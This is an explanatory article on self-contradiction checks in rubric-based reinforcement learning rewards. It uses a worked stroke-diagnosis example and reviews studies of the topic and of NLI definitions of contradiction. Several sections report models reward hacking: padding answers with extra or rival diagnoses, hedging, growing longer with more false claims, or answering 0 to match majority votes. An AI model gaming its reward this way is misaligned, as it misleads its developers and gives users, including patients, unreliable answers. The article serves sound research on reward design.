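# Checking an answer for self-contradiction as part of a training reward

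## How a reward that counts items can pay for incompatible claims

A consistency check is the part of an automatic grader that looks for self-contradiction, meaning two or more claims in the same answer that cannot all be true. It is useful when developers train language models on open-ended questions. A program can check a mathematics answer against the known result or test code by running it, but there is no comparable check for a question about a rash or a rental contract. For such questions, developers list the points a good answer should contain, often with another language model's help, and reward the model in training for each point it covers. This is called rubric-based reinforcement learning. Because the grader looks for the listed points and mostly ignores the rest of the answer, an answer that makes the right point and then contradicts it can receive the same reward as one that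 makes only the right point.

### From prompt to update

The list is called a rubric, and each item on it is a criterion with a weight. In each training cycle, the model being trained, called the policy, receives a prompt and writes several answers, typically eight or sixteen, called rollouts. A second language model, the judge, reads each rollout alongside the rubric and marks every item as met or not met. The reward is the weighted sum of those marks. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the policy to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

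Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward in a form that covers both virtues and faults:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\,g_k \;+\; \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here w_k is the weight of item k, and g_k is 1 if the judge finds that the item holds for the answer and 0 if not. Items with positive weight describe things the answer should have and add to the reward when they hold, while items with negative weight describe faults and add to the reward when they do not hold. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the simplest version, in which all weights are equal and the reward is the fraction of items met.

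The judge in the Mahmoud study receives the whole rubric in one call and returns an explanation and a yes-or-no verdict for each item. Under its instructions, an item with several parts fails if any part fails. But the instructions don't require the judge to compare one passage of the answer with another, so nothing prompts that comparison unless an item calls for it.

The usual optimisation algorithm is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. It scores each rollout against the other rollouts for the same prompt. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, give the score, called the advantage, as

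$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where r_i is the reward of rollout i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. The same advantage applies to every token of the rollout (a token is a word or piece of a word). So if an answer earns its reward with one sentence and contradicts that sentence three paragraphs later, the update reinforces both.

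### An answer with two diagnoses

Suppose a doctor describes a 70-year-old man whose right arm went weak an hour ago, and asks for the diagnosis and the next steps. The man is having a stroke, which can be ischaemic, from a blocked artery, or haemorrhagic, from a burst one. The difference matters because the drug that dissolves a clot can kill a patient who is bleeding. In this case the right diagnosis is ischaemic, and the rubric has four items.

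| Item | Weight |
|---|---|
| States that the stroke is ischaemic | 5 |
| Says that the patient needs a brain scan at once | 3 |
| Recommends checking the heart rhythm | 2 |
| Advises sending the patient home | −2 |

One rollout states that the stroke is ischaemic (5 points), requests a scan (3) and keeps the patient in hospital rather than sending them home (2), but omits the heart rhythm. It scores 10 of 12 points, a reward of 0.83. A second rollout is identical except that it diagnoses a haemorrhagic stroke, so it loses the first item and scores 5 of 12, or 0.42. A third states at the start that the cause is a blocked artery and not bleeding, and later that the cause is bleeding and not a blocked artery. It asserts both claims rather than offering them as alternatives. Its reward is still 0.83, because it meets the first item by stating that the stroke is ischaemic, and no item covers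 the claim that the cause is bleeding.

In a GRPO group of four with one right answer, two wrong ones and one that gives both diagnoses, the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.21. The right answer and the contradictory one each get an advantage of +1, and the two wrong ones get −1. Over many prompts, naming both diagnoses earns a higher average reward than committing to one, and the gap grows as the policy becomes less accurate. If the policy picks the right diagnosis 60% of the time, committing to one earns 0.67 on average, while naming both always earns 0.83.

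A rubric writer could fix this case by adding a negative item for "states that the stroke is haemorrhagic". That works for one foreseeable mistake, but most questions have many more wrong answers than right ones, and the writer would have to anticipate each of them.

A more careful judge would not help much either, because the judge in the stroke example made no mistake. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noise in automatic grading, separates verifier error, where the judge misapplies a criterion, from specification error, where the criteria themselves leave something out. It points out that a better judge fixes only verifier error.

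A judge might still reject the third answer because it never settles on a diagnosis. Yu and colleagues built 250 responses that analyse a visual question without selecting a final answer, though they may mention the correct one several times. The grader they trained for the job, which was 95.0% accurate on ordinary responses, wrongly gave credit 11.5% of the time. Removing its deterministic matching step raised that to 15.1%. These responses commit to no answer rather than to two, so the error rates do not carry over directly. They do suggest that a judge often catches the problem, but misses it often enough for a policy to find the misses in thousands of attempts.

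### What training on such rewards did to answers

The stroke case is an arithmetic illustration, and the best evidence on real rubrics comes from Mahmoud and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts, using rubrics from a public collection called RubricHub. They trained in each domain once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models that took no part in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the results. On medical items, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority 82.9% of the time and the strong judge 92.1%.

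Much of the apparent progress under the weak judge was judge error. By the end of medical training, all three panel members rejected 65% of the newly credited items, up from 39% at the start. Under the strong judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. The strong-judge run is therefore the better one to examine, because its reward mostly measured what the rubric described.

Training still led to reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without raising the quality it stands for, and this did not depend on a judge that was easily fooled. With the rubric, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same panel preferred the untrained base model's answers on 78.4%. Neither comparison ended in a tie on 432 prompts, and on 304 of those the panel preferred the trained model with the rubric and the base model without it. On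 a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

The composition of the rubrics may explain this. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 items from 500 prompts by what each one checks. Presence-based items, which reward the answer for containing something, carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based items, which concern errors or unwanted content, carried 8.6%, and the remaining 1.1% fitted neither class. Over training, the share of presence-based items met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based items met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The negative half of the reward formula had no effect in these runs because every weight in the data was positive. Prohibitions were written as ordinary items phrased in the negative.

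One of those items is "The answer contains no medically incorrect statements or internal contradictions," so some rubrics already include a kind of consistency check. But its whole category, which is mostly about factual truth, holds 3.6% of the weight. A policy that met none of the category's items would lose about 0.036 of its reward on average, and it could make up for that by mentioning a few more symptoms. Over training, the rate at which answers met items in this category rose by 2.9 points, compared with 34.9 points for items that call for a safety disclaimer.

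Answers also grew longer, from 2,086 characters to 5,778, and contained more incorrect claims. Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints on the same prompt and found that answers meeting more presence-based items had more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). The correlation with the error rate, the share of claims that were wrong, was practically zero. The policy seems to make more claims at the same level of reliability. The researchers make no causal claim.

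The study extracted claims and checked whether they were true, but it did not compare the claims within an answer or count self-contradictions. The rubric-free judges had instructions to count false claims and fabricated references, so a contradiction could have lowered an answer's mark for factual correctness, but readers cannot work out from that mark how many contradictions the answer contained. Longer answers may contain more contradictions, because twenty claims make 190 pairs and sixty make 1,770, and any pair could conflict, but the study did not measure this.

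The broader result also held when Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, trained the same base model on the same medical collection with a different judge. Rubric coverage rose from 22.6% to 35.7%, but precision, the share of sentence-sized units that were both necessary and factually correct, fell from 46.6% to 25.5%. Answers grew from 2,432 characters to 9,195, and the trained model won 3.1% of comparisons against the untrained one. Ryu and colleagues call the standard reward a recall objective because it measures how much of the wanted content is present and has no term for unwanted content. They also tried adding two general items to every rubric, one for necessity and one for factual correctness, but the win rate rose only to 4.3%. Adding "does not contradict itself" to each rubric would probably help just as little, because the many other items can easily outweigh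 it.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to adding up item scores. In its medical experiments, with a different base model, rubric coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while the score on physician-written criteria held out from training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Shortening the trained answers by 42% did not restore that score, so length alone does not explain the drop. The paper's most useful test edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a concrete item without analysing it added 7.3 points. Recommending an unwarranted high-risk test added 0.3 and deleting the key recommendation subtracted 0.9, both no larger than the effect of a harmless paraphrase. A reward that gives 7.3 points for naming an item without analysis will also give points for a second, incompatible diagnosis if the rubric lists it. Adding a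 rival diagnosis to the same answers would test this directly with little extra work.

The damage is worst in medicine. In science, the two rubric-free judges in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* disagreed about whether training had made the answers worse. In creative writing, both clearly preferred the trained model.

### Reports of policies that name several answers

There is little direct evidence that policies learn to contradict themselves for reward. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 describe related behaviour, mostly in a sentence or two.

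The closest case comes from pathology. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model when the correct disease appeared in its list of diagnoses. They report that models "systematically append rare diseases to every case to earn scores". Listing candidate diagnoses is normal medical practice and not a contradiction, but padding every list with the same rare diseases is another form of the two-diagnoses trick. Their reward shrinks as the list grows. With their settings for the final diagnosis, the correct disease earns 1 on its own, 0.66 if it is first in a list of two, and 0.34 if it is second. They also apply a penalty when the judge finds factual errors or contradictions in the diagnoses, such as a disease that the patient's sex rules out. They do not say how often that happened.

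A vague answer can earn reward just as a list of incompatible answers can. Two papers describe replies that covered several possibilities at once, though neither counted the cases. In pilot runs for *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), two models that handle images and text, a carelessly designed grader gave high reward to the reply "a correct number between 0 and 10" on a counting problem. The behaviour appeared after more than 500 training iterations, so a short test run would have missed it. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) mentions a policy that used parentheses to fit several possible lines of dialogue into one reply, which worked on the small model serving as judge but less well on Claude-4.5-Opus, a much stronger model.

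The only actual measurement is evidence against this problem. *SanSi* (2026) trained a model to give short factual answers, and their average length grew from 2.6 words to 3.6 under one version of the reward and 5.5 under another. Graders marked at most 0.7% of answers as hedged under any version, so the model was rarely using the extra words to guess several times. The additions were mostly harmless, such as the year after a film title.

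This problem may affect final-answer rewards less, because the judge can compare the whole reply with a single target. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a judge prompt as a reward, and the prompt allows hedging only if the reply includes the full correct answer and contains no incorrect information or contradictions. The stroke answer with two diagnoses would earn no reward under that rule. An item-by-item rubric lacks such a rule unless someone adds it.

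### Three comparisons that go by the name of consistency

Papers use "consistency" for at least three comparisons. A grader can compare the claims in an answer with each other, which is the check discussed here. It can also compare the answer with other answers sampled for the same prompt, or compare the answer's claims with outside facts from a reference answer, a document or the judge's knowledge. These comparisons can give very different results, as the stroke case shows.

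| Answer (the truth is ischaemic) | Conflict within the answer | Conflict with other samples | Conflict with the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ischaemic; half the other rollouts differ | No | Yes | No |
| Haemorrhagic; all other rollouts agree | No | No | Yes |
| Both; all other rollouts also name both | Yes | No | Yes |

Agreement between samples is the easiest signal to mistake for self-consistency within an answer, and training on it can go badly. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model trained on science questions with a reward for matching the majority of its own rollouts. By step 846 it answered 0 regardless of the question, so all the rollouts agreed and got full reward. In the printed examples, the reasoning reaches the correct result, 68.4 grams in one case, but the final answer is still 0, which contradicts that reasoning. GRPO also compares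 rollouts, but only by their rewards, not by whether their contents agree.

If two claims cannot both be true, at least one of them is false, so a perfect fact-checker would catch every self-contradiction. But an answer can contain a factual error without contradicting itself. Yang and colleagues give the example of an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France, places it in Asia, and gets full reward because the rubric covers only the capital. The answer's claims don't conflict with each other, so finding the error requires knowing where France is.

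So the case for a separate consistency check depends on fact-checkers being imperfect, and they are. Ryu and colleagues compared five candidate judges with the majority verdict of three frontier models and found correlations on factual correctness between 0.35 and 0.70. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether model-written rubrics reward answers that go beyond the evidence. On one fixed set of 45 rubrics, answers and scores, the measured failure rate was 33.3%, 75.6% or 66.7%, depending only on the setup of the model that checks answers against the evidence. By contrast, a grader can flag the stroke answer without determining which diagnosis is right, as long as it recognises that a single stroke cannot have both causes.

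Checking an answer for consistency requires less knowledge than checking its accuracy, but it misses an error that the answer repeats throughout. One of Qin and colleagues' tasks asks for a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, and the supplied evidence includes no prevention trials. The model-written rubric gave full credit for "0.0%", as if missing evidence were evidence of no effect. An answer that confidently asserted 0.0% scored 100, while an honest one that explained why the evidence supports no figure scored 36. Across eleven rubric-writing models, this kind of exploit succeeded on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks. A consistency check would not catch the 0.0% answer, because it makes one unsupported claim and never contradicts it.

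## Deciding which statements count as a contradiction

Before a grader can look for contradictions, its designers have to decide what counts as one. The stroke answer is an easy case because it affirms bleeding in one place and denies it in another. It is harder to judge an answer that gives different doses for two age groups, reports a dispute between doctors, or corrects itself halfway through. A narrow definition lets the policy keep its reward for incompatible claims, while a wide one reduces its reward for careful answers.

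### Impossible together, or only very unlikely

The usual starting point is still Aristotle's version of the principle, that the same thing cannot both have and lack a property at the same time and in the same respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006) distinguishes two kinds of opposition that fall under this principle. "She is sitting" and "she is not sitting" are contradictories, so exactly one of them is true. "He is happy" and "he is sad" are contraries, which cannot both be true but can both be false. The two stroke diagnoses are contraries, since the man might have had a seizure instead. A consistency check can treat both kinds alike because it only needs to establish that the claims cannot both be true.

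On the strict test, claims contradict each other only if no possible situation makes them all true. Few pairs in ordinary prose meet that standard. The annotation instructions in *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) give "Mary is on a vacation in Florida" and "Mary is at the office, working" as a contradiction. Both could be true if Mary were working at an office in Florida during her vacation, but hardly anyone would read the sentences that way.

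A looser test comes from *Finding Contradictions in Text*, a 2008 paper by Marie-Catherine de Marneffe, Anna Rafferty and Christopher Manning. The same researchers restate it in *Identifying Conflicting Information in Texts*, where two texts contradict each other if they are "extremely unlikely to be considered true simultaneously". In one of their pairs, one text says that Microsoft Israel, one of the company's first foreign branches, opened in 1989, and the other says that Microsoft itself was established in 1989. A company could open a foreign branch in its first year, so the pair is not a contradiction under the strict test, but it is under the looser one.

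Taken literally, the looser test can wrongly flag long answers as contradictory. Sixty unrelated claims that are each 95% likely to be true have only about a 5% chance of all being true, even though none of them conflict. A better test is whether accepting one claim, p, makes another claim, q, nearly impossible, so that P(q | p) is close to zero even though P(q) is not.

People can apply the looser test fairly consistently to general text. De Marneffe and colleagues compared their labels on one test set with those of a US standards agency and found a kappa of 0.81, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect. They also mention that another team had low agreement on contradictions about protein interactions. The only explanation they suggest is that scientific material is hard. This low agreement is a concern for rubric training, which often uses medical and scientific questions.

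### The forms a contradiction takes

De Marneffe and colleagues sort contradictions into two groups by the kind of understanding they require. The table gives a simplified example of each type, several from the paper.

| Group | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly visible on the surface | Antonyms | The drug raises blood pressure. / The drug lowers blood pressure. |
| | Negation | Juries, not judges, must impose the sentence. / Only judges can impose it. |
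| | Numbers and dates | The strike killed 50 people. / The strike killed 78 people. |
| Needs more inference | Factive verbs (verbs that settle whether something happened) | The bombers did not manage to enter the embassy. / The bombers entered the embassy. |
| | Modal verbs | The court may award the winner legal fees. / The winner may not recover legal fees. |
| | Sentence structure | Santer succeeded Delors. / Delors succeeded Santer. |
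| | Word meaning | The board welcomed the offer. / The offer dismayed the board. |
| | World knowledge | Microsoft opened an early foreign branch in 1989. / Microsoft was founded in 1989. |

More than half of the 131 contradictions that the team collected from real text belonged to the surface group. The group's share was smaller in RTE3, a collection of sentence pairs for testing textual inference, where it made up 26 of 80 contradictions in the development set and 19 of 72 in the test set. A grader that looks only for opposite words and mismatched numbers could therefore miss a large share of contradictions. *CONTRADOC* (Li, Raheja and Kumar, 2023) uses eight types, including inconsistent emotions and effects that do not match their causes.

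Surface signs of contradiction can also mislead. The paper's example for numbers is a rising death toll, reported first as "more than 50" and later as 78. The figures seem to conflict only if a reader ignores when each was reported, and even then "more than 50" does not exclude 78.

### Whether two sentences describe one event

"A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "a boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" if both sentences describe the same sinking. If they describe two different sinkings, they are unrelated. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) use this pair in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* to explain why they had to decide when annotators should assume that two sentences describe the same event. They were building SNLI, a set of 570,152 sentence pairs for natural language inference, which means classifying a pair of texts as entailment (the first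 makes the second true), contradiction or neutral. If annotators never assume a shared event, they will find contradictions only between broad universal statements, but if they always assume one, "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today", because a single event can't be both.

Bowman and colleagues tied each pair of sentences to a photograph. Workers read a caption, such as one about two dogs running through a field, and wrote another that was definitely false of the same photo, such as "The pets are sitting on a couch." With the scene fixed, people mostly agreed on the labels. In a recheck of 56,951 pairs, at least three of five annotators chose the same label for 98%. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) extended the task to more abstract genres and, after trial and error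 with the instructions, reached nearly the same agreement.

The same-event assumption becomes a problem when a model trained on such data judges sentences that don't describe a shared photo. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from SNLI. In one sentence a race car starts up in front of a crowd, and in the other a man drives down a lonely road. All five annotators called the pair a contradiction, but without the shared photo the sentences are probably about different roads. The researchers also paired claims with Wikipedia sentences that were mostly about something else. A model trained on five NLI datasets found 92% of the real contradictions, but only 16% of its contradiction verdicts were correct. The researchers had chosen pairs that already misled a similar model, so the 16% is not an estimate for ordinary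 text.

Assuming that two claims refer to the same thing is safer within one answer, because every claim responds to the same prompt, but the assumption can still be wrong. "The starting dose is 500 mg" and "the starting dose is 250 mg" are compatible if the first is for adults and the second for children. De Marneffe and colleagues suggest considering how often the kind of event described happens. Princess Diana died once, so two statements that give different places for her death contradict each other, whereas two reports of attacks on Iraqi convoys probably describe different attacks. By that reasoning, a judge can assume that an answer about one patient's stroke refers to the same stroke throughout, but it should check whom each dose is for.

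Two statements on the same topic don't necessarily contradict each other. One of de Marneffe and colleagues' false alarms was a pair of statements about Nike's results, one saying that profit rose 32% and the other that US orders rose 12%. Profit and orders are different quantities, so both statements can be true. *Too much evidence, too little time* (2026) describes a system for summarising clinical evidence that reports a conflict only if two claims have opposed relations, such as "reduces" and "increases", and a text-similarity score of at least 0.5 but below 0.8. Above 0.8, it treats them as duplicates. That upper limit looks risky because two sentences that differ only in "reduces" and "increases" share nearly all their words and may well score above it.

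### Claims that conflict only as a group

Some contradictions appear only when three or more claims are considered together. For example, "all members voted", "Ana is a member" and "Ana did not vote" cannot all be true, although any two of them can. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) uses the term minimal unsatisfiable subset for a group of claims that cannot all be true but becomes consistent if any one is removed. An ordinary contradiction is such a group with two claims.

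A contradiction can take more than three statements to produce. He and colleagues prove that statements can be consistent in every pair but inconsistent as a whole, using an argument related to graph colouring. If a clinic has only two shifts, for example, Ana and Ben can work different shifts, as can Ben and Cara, or Ana and Cara. Any two of these statements can be true together, but all three cannot. With four people and three shifts, it takes all six such statements to produce the conflict.

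Three statements in an answer can contradict each other when taken together, even if no two of them do. In an advice-giving answer, the likeliest case is probably a general warning, a fact about the reader and a recommendation, such as "Nobody on this drug should eat grapefruit," "You are on this drug" and "Have grapefruit for breakfast." A definition of contradiction should include such cases. How often they occur in ordinary answers is an open question, because the main test sets contain conflicts that researchers built in.

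In *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025) had a language model write sets of three documents in which the third was meant to make the first two incompatible. Human annotators saw a conflict in only 17 of 40 sets. The researchers take this as a sign that the contradictions are subtle, but some of the sets may not contain one. In one printed example, a family always holidays somewhere tropical in winter, enjoys skiing every winter, and takes only one holiday a year. These statements conflict only if the family cannot ski near home. In another, the first two documents are identical descriptions of an artist, and the third describes someone devoted to a single pursuit, which fits both.

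*Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (Song, Son and Lee, 2025) compared asking GPT-4o to check every pair of statements in a set with asking it to check the whole set at once. On question-and-answer sets, the whole-set method scored 0.93 and the pairwise method 0.57 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights both classes equally. The pairwise method did badly mainly because it called too many sets inconsistent. Every inconsistent set in that data contains a contradictory pair, so the gap doesn't show that joint conflicts, in which no two statements contradict each other, are common.

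Whether a judge can use the wider definition depends on the model. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) tested models on sets of statements about the relative positions of objects that could not all be true. GPT-4o detected the contradiction in 15% of cases, while o4-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, detected it in 99%.

### Recommendations that no one can follow together

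"Give the clot-dissolving drug now" is an instruction, so it is neither true nor false. A grader can compare it with "do not give clot-dissolving drugs" by rewriting both as claims about what the doctor should do. The logic of "must" and "may" then settles most cases. "Must" conflicts with both "must not" and "need not", and "may" conflicts with "must not". "You may" and "you need not" are compatible because they leave the choice open.

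For two firm recommendations, the judge can check whether the reader could follow both. A reader can rest and drink water, for example, but cannot stay in bed all day and go for a walk at noon. This check does not work for permissions, because an answer can allow two incompatible options without requiring the reader to do both.

NLI data gives a model little practice with contradictions that depend on modal verbs. *Detecting Logical Relation In Contract Clauses* (2021) notes that SNLI consists of descriptive sentences in the present tense, which limits its use for contracts, where conflicts often take this form. The same limitation would affect medical and legal advice.

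### Asserting a claim and merely mentioning it

An answer can contain two incompatible statements without asserting both. De Marneffe and colleagues count two sources as contradictory when one describes a man jumping over a ticket barrier in a padded jacket and the other describes him walking in calmly in a denim one. This suits their system, which is for analysts who want to know when sources disagree, but in a training reward the same rule would penalise an answer for accurately reporting the disagreement. Similarly, He and colleagues warn that the inconsistencies their own method finds may reflect legitimate disagreement between sources, and that removing claims automatically could suppress valid minority evidence.

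However, an answer can attribute a claim to a source and still endorse it. "The trial proved that the drug works" implies that the drug works, while "the manufacturer says the drug works" only reports a claim. If the answer later states that the drug does not work, it contradicts the first statement but not the second.

Conditional statements and suppositions can also look like contradictions when they are not. "If the scan shows bleeding, withhold the drug" and "if it shows no bleeding, give it" are parts of one plan. "Suppose the artery is blocked" does not claim that the artery is blocked, and a writer may suppose something in order to show that it is false. Even an explicit denial may not be a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "That's not a car, it's a Volkswagen", in which the speaker objects to the word "car" but does not mean that a Volkswagen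 isn't one.

An answer can correct itself without contradiction if it clearly withdraws the earlier statement, as in "The dose is 50 mg; no, that is wrong, it is 5 mg." But giving the dose as 50 mg in the first paragraph and 5 mg in the last, without comment, is a contradiction.

When an answer lists candidates with probabilities, the probabilities are the claims to compare. An answer that puts ischaemic stroke at 70% and haemorrhagic stroke at 20% is consistent. An answer that puts them at 70% and 60% is inconsistent if it treats them as mutually exclusive, because the total exceeds 100%. "It may be either" is also consistent, even when the doctor needed a decision. Failing to commit is a separate fault and needs its own rubric item.

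If the judge applied these exemptions only to the consistency check, the policy could exploit them. An answer could name one diagnosis, withdraw it, name another and still earn the points for the first. The judge should therefore use the same standard when marking items, so that a claim the answer only mentions or has withdrawn does not meet an item that requires the answer to state it.

### A decision rule

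A judge could apply the following rule to a pair of claims, or to a larger group:

1. The claims concern the same subject, at the same time, under the same conditions and in the same respect.
2. The answer asserts all of them and has not withdrawn any.
3. They cannot all hold, given what a competent reader in the field takes for granted. Firm recommendations fail this test if nobody could follow them all.

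The judge flags a contradiction only if all three conditions are met, and does not flag doubtful cases. The judge prompt in *KnowMT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of long answers in multi-turn conversations, has a similar default. It does not count statements as contradictory if they are unrelated or could both be true. That prompt forbids using outside knowledge, but the rule here allows it because a judge without it might not recognize that "blocked artery" and "burst artery" are rival explanations of the same stroke.

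| Pair | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A blocked artery caused this stroke. / Bleeding, not a blockage, caused this stroke. | Flag | Same stroke, both asserted, incompatible |
| The stroke began with a blocked artery. / Three days later, the damaged area started to bleed. | No flag | Different times |
| You must give two months' notice. / You can leave this flat without notice. | Flag | Same tenancy, and "must" excludes "need not" |
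| One guideline recommends aspirin at once. / Another recommends waiting a day. | No flag | The answer reports both and endorses neither |
| The treatment is safe. / The treatment can cause serious bleeding. | No flag, but arguable | "Safe" may mean acceptable risk |

Judges will disagree most about pairs like the last one. Doctors often use "safe" to mean that the benefits outweigh the risks, and in that sense both sentences can be true. If the answer contained "no serious side effects" instead, the judge should flag it. Because judges default to not flagging, they will miss some answers that contradict themselves in vague terms, and a policy might learn to keep its incompatible claims vague.

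## What studies of self-contradictory hallucination measured

Estimates of how often models contradict themselves depend on where researchers get the two conflicting claims. The study that started this line of research reported contradictions in 15.7% to 22.9% of sentences, but it got the second claim by asking the model to write the same sentence again. Studies that look for both claims in one finished answer find much lower rates, often below 1% for strong models.

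### Writing the same sentence twice

In *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs* (2023), Mündler, He and colleagues had four models write encyclopedia-style descriptions of 30 subjects. Each model described each subject three times, which gave 360 texts of about 7 to 13 sentences each. The researchers illustrate their three-step method with a description of William T. Freeman, a computer scientist at MIT.

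1. **Trigger.** ChatGPT has written "He was born on August 15, 1955, in the United States." A small extraction program reduces the sentence to a subject, a relation and an object. The researchers then show ChatGPT the text that came before the sentence, along with "He; was born" and a blank, and ask for the next sentence. ChatGPT writes "He was born in 1960."
2. **Detect.** A judge, in this case ChatGPT again, reads the earlier text and both sentences, explains whether they contradict each other and then answers yes or no. It answers yes.
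3. **Revise.** The same judge removes the conflicting detail from the original sentence and keeps the rest, leaving "William T. Freeman was born in the United States." The procedure runs over the whole text three times, and the researchers delete any sentence that still conflicts.

Asking the model to fill in a blank worked better than asking for a rephrasing or a plain continuation. Rephrasing gave the model too little freedom to state a different fact, and continuation gave it too much freedom to change the subject.

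Wikipedia gives Freeman's birth year as 1957, so both sentences are wrong. In 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions, neither sentence was true, so deleting the disputed detail is safer than choosing one version.

| Model that wrote the text | Sentences with a triggered contradiction | Share of contradictions that annotators could not verify online | F1 of ChatGPT as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15.7% | 27.5% | 79.9% |
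| ChatGPT | 17.7% | 35.2% | 83.7% |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | 19.0% | 30.1% | 80.2% |
| Vicuna-13B | 22.9% | 20.5% | 78.6% |

F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are correct, with recall, the share of contradictions that the judge finds. When ChatGPT judged its own text, its precision was 84.2% and its recall was 83.2%. GPT-4 did slightly better, while Vicuna-13B found only a quarter of the contradictions. With ChatGPT as judge, revision removed 76% to 90% of the contradictions and kept at least 95% of the informative facts.

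The third column gives the study's strongest reason for checking consistency. Annotators searched Wikipedia and the web, and for 35.2% of ChatGPT's contradictions they found nothing that settled the matter. A fact-checker that relies on search could not have resolved those cases. Giving the model retrieved text also helped less than one might expect. On short factual questions, the share of ChatGPT's answers that the judge flagged fell from 18.2% to 12.7%.

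### What the 17.7% figure counts

ChatGPT's description of Freeman gives only one birth year, so a reader would not have seen a contradiction in it. ChatGPT gave the second year only because the researchers asked for it. The rate therefore measures how uncertain the model is about its facts, and it could be high even for a model whose individual answers never contradict themselves.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote their descriptions at temperature 1, which leaves some randomness in word choice, and the second sentences at temperature 0, which always picks the most likely word. For these two models, the contradiction rate is therefore roughly how often a sampled fact differs from the model's most likely one. If a model gives 1960 a 70% chance of being Freeman's birth year and 1955 a 30% chance, about 30% of its descriptions will produce a contradiction in this test. The test can also miss contradictions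 that a reader would notice. An answer might say in one paragraph that Freeman was born in 1960 and in another that he turned 20 in 1975, and resampling either sentence with the same earlier text could give the same fact again.

Mündler and colleagues' framework handles only pairs of sentences sampled at the same position, and they leave contradictions between different positions to future work. But their abstract reports self-contradictions "in 17.7% of all sentences produced by ChatGPT", which is easy to misread. *Know When to Stop* (2026), a paper on shortening models' reasoning, repeats the figure as a rate of contradictions in ChatGPT's sentences without mentioning the resampling. A developer who read the figure that way would greatly overestimate how many contradictions a consistency check could find.

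The detection score of about 80% doesn't directly apply to a consistency check either, because the judge received two sentences about the same subject and relation and only had to compare them. A consistency check must first find the conflicting pair among perhaps hundreds. Even without that search, detection used 79 times as many tokens as writing the text.

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, compared whole answers instead of single sentences. They sampled 20 further answers to the same prompt and checked each sentence of the original against all of them. In the version that uses an NLI classifier, the score of sentence i is

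$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} P(\text{contradict} \mid r_i, S^n)$$

where r_i is the sentence, S^n is the nth sampled answer and N is 20. A high score suggests that the model made the sentence up, on the reasoning that facts a model knows will recur across samples while invented ones will vary. Another version asks a language model whether each sample supports the sentence and counts every "no" against it. A true detail that the other samples simply leave out can therefore look invented.

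SelfCheckGPT is designed to find false statements and uses disagreement between samples as evidence. This approach suited its test data, 238 GPT-3 passages in which annotators found 73% of the sentences at least partly inaccurate. But disagreement between samples is a poor guide to contradictions within an answer. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) gives a recent example, in which two runs of Claude 4.7 answered a question about whether HTTPS makes a website safe. According to one answer, HTTPS guarantees both encryption and domain validation; according to the other, it guarantees only encryption. Both answers scored at least 9 for quality. Because the contradiction is between the two answers, checking each one separately would give no reason to flag either.

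### Reasoning that does not match the answer

Other researchers looked for conflicts between a model's answer and its written reasoning. Liu, Sanyal and colleagues (2023) used short puzzles about pronouns in *Self-Contradictory Reasoning Evaluation and Detection*. In one, a cleaner is angry with a farmer "because she brought lots of dirt", and the model has to work out who "she" is. One model first wrote that the farmer brought the dirt, but concluded that "she" was the cleaner.

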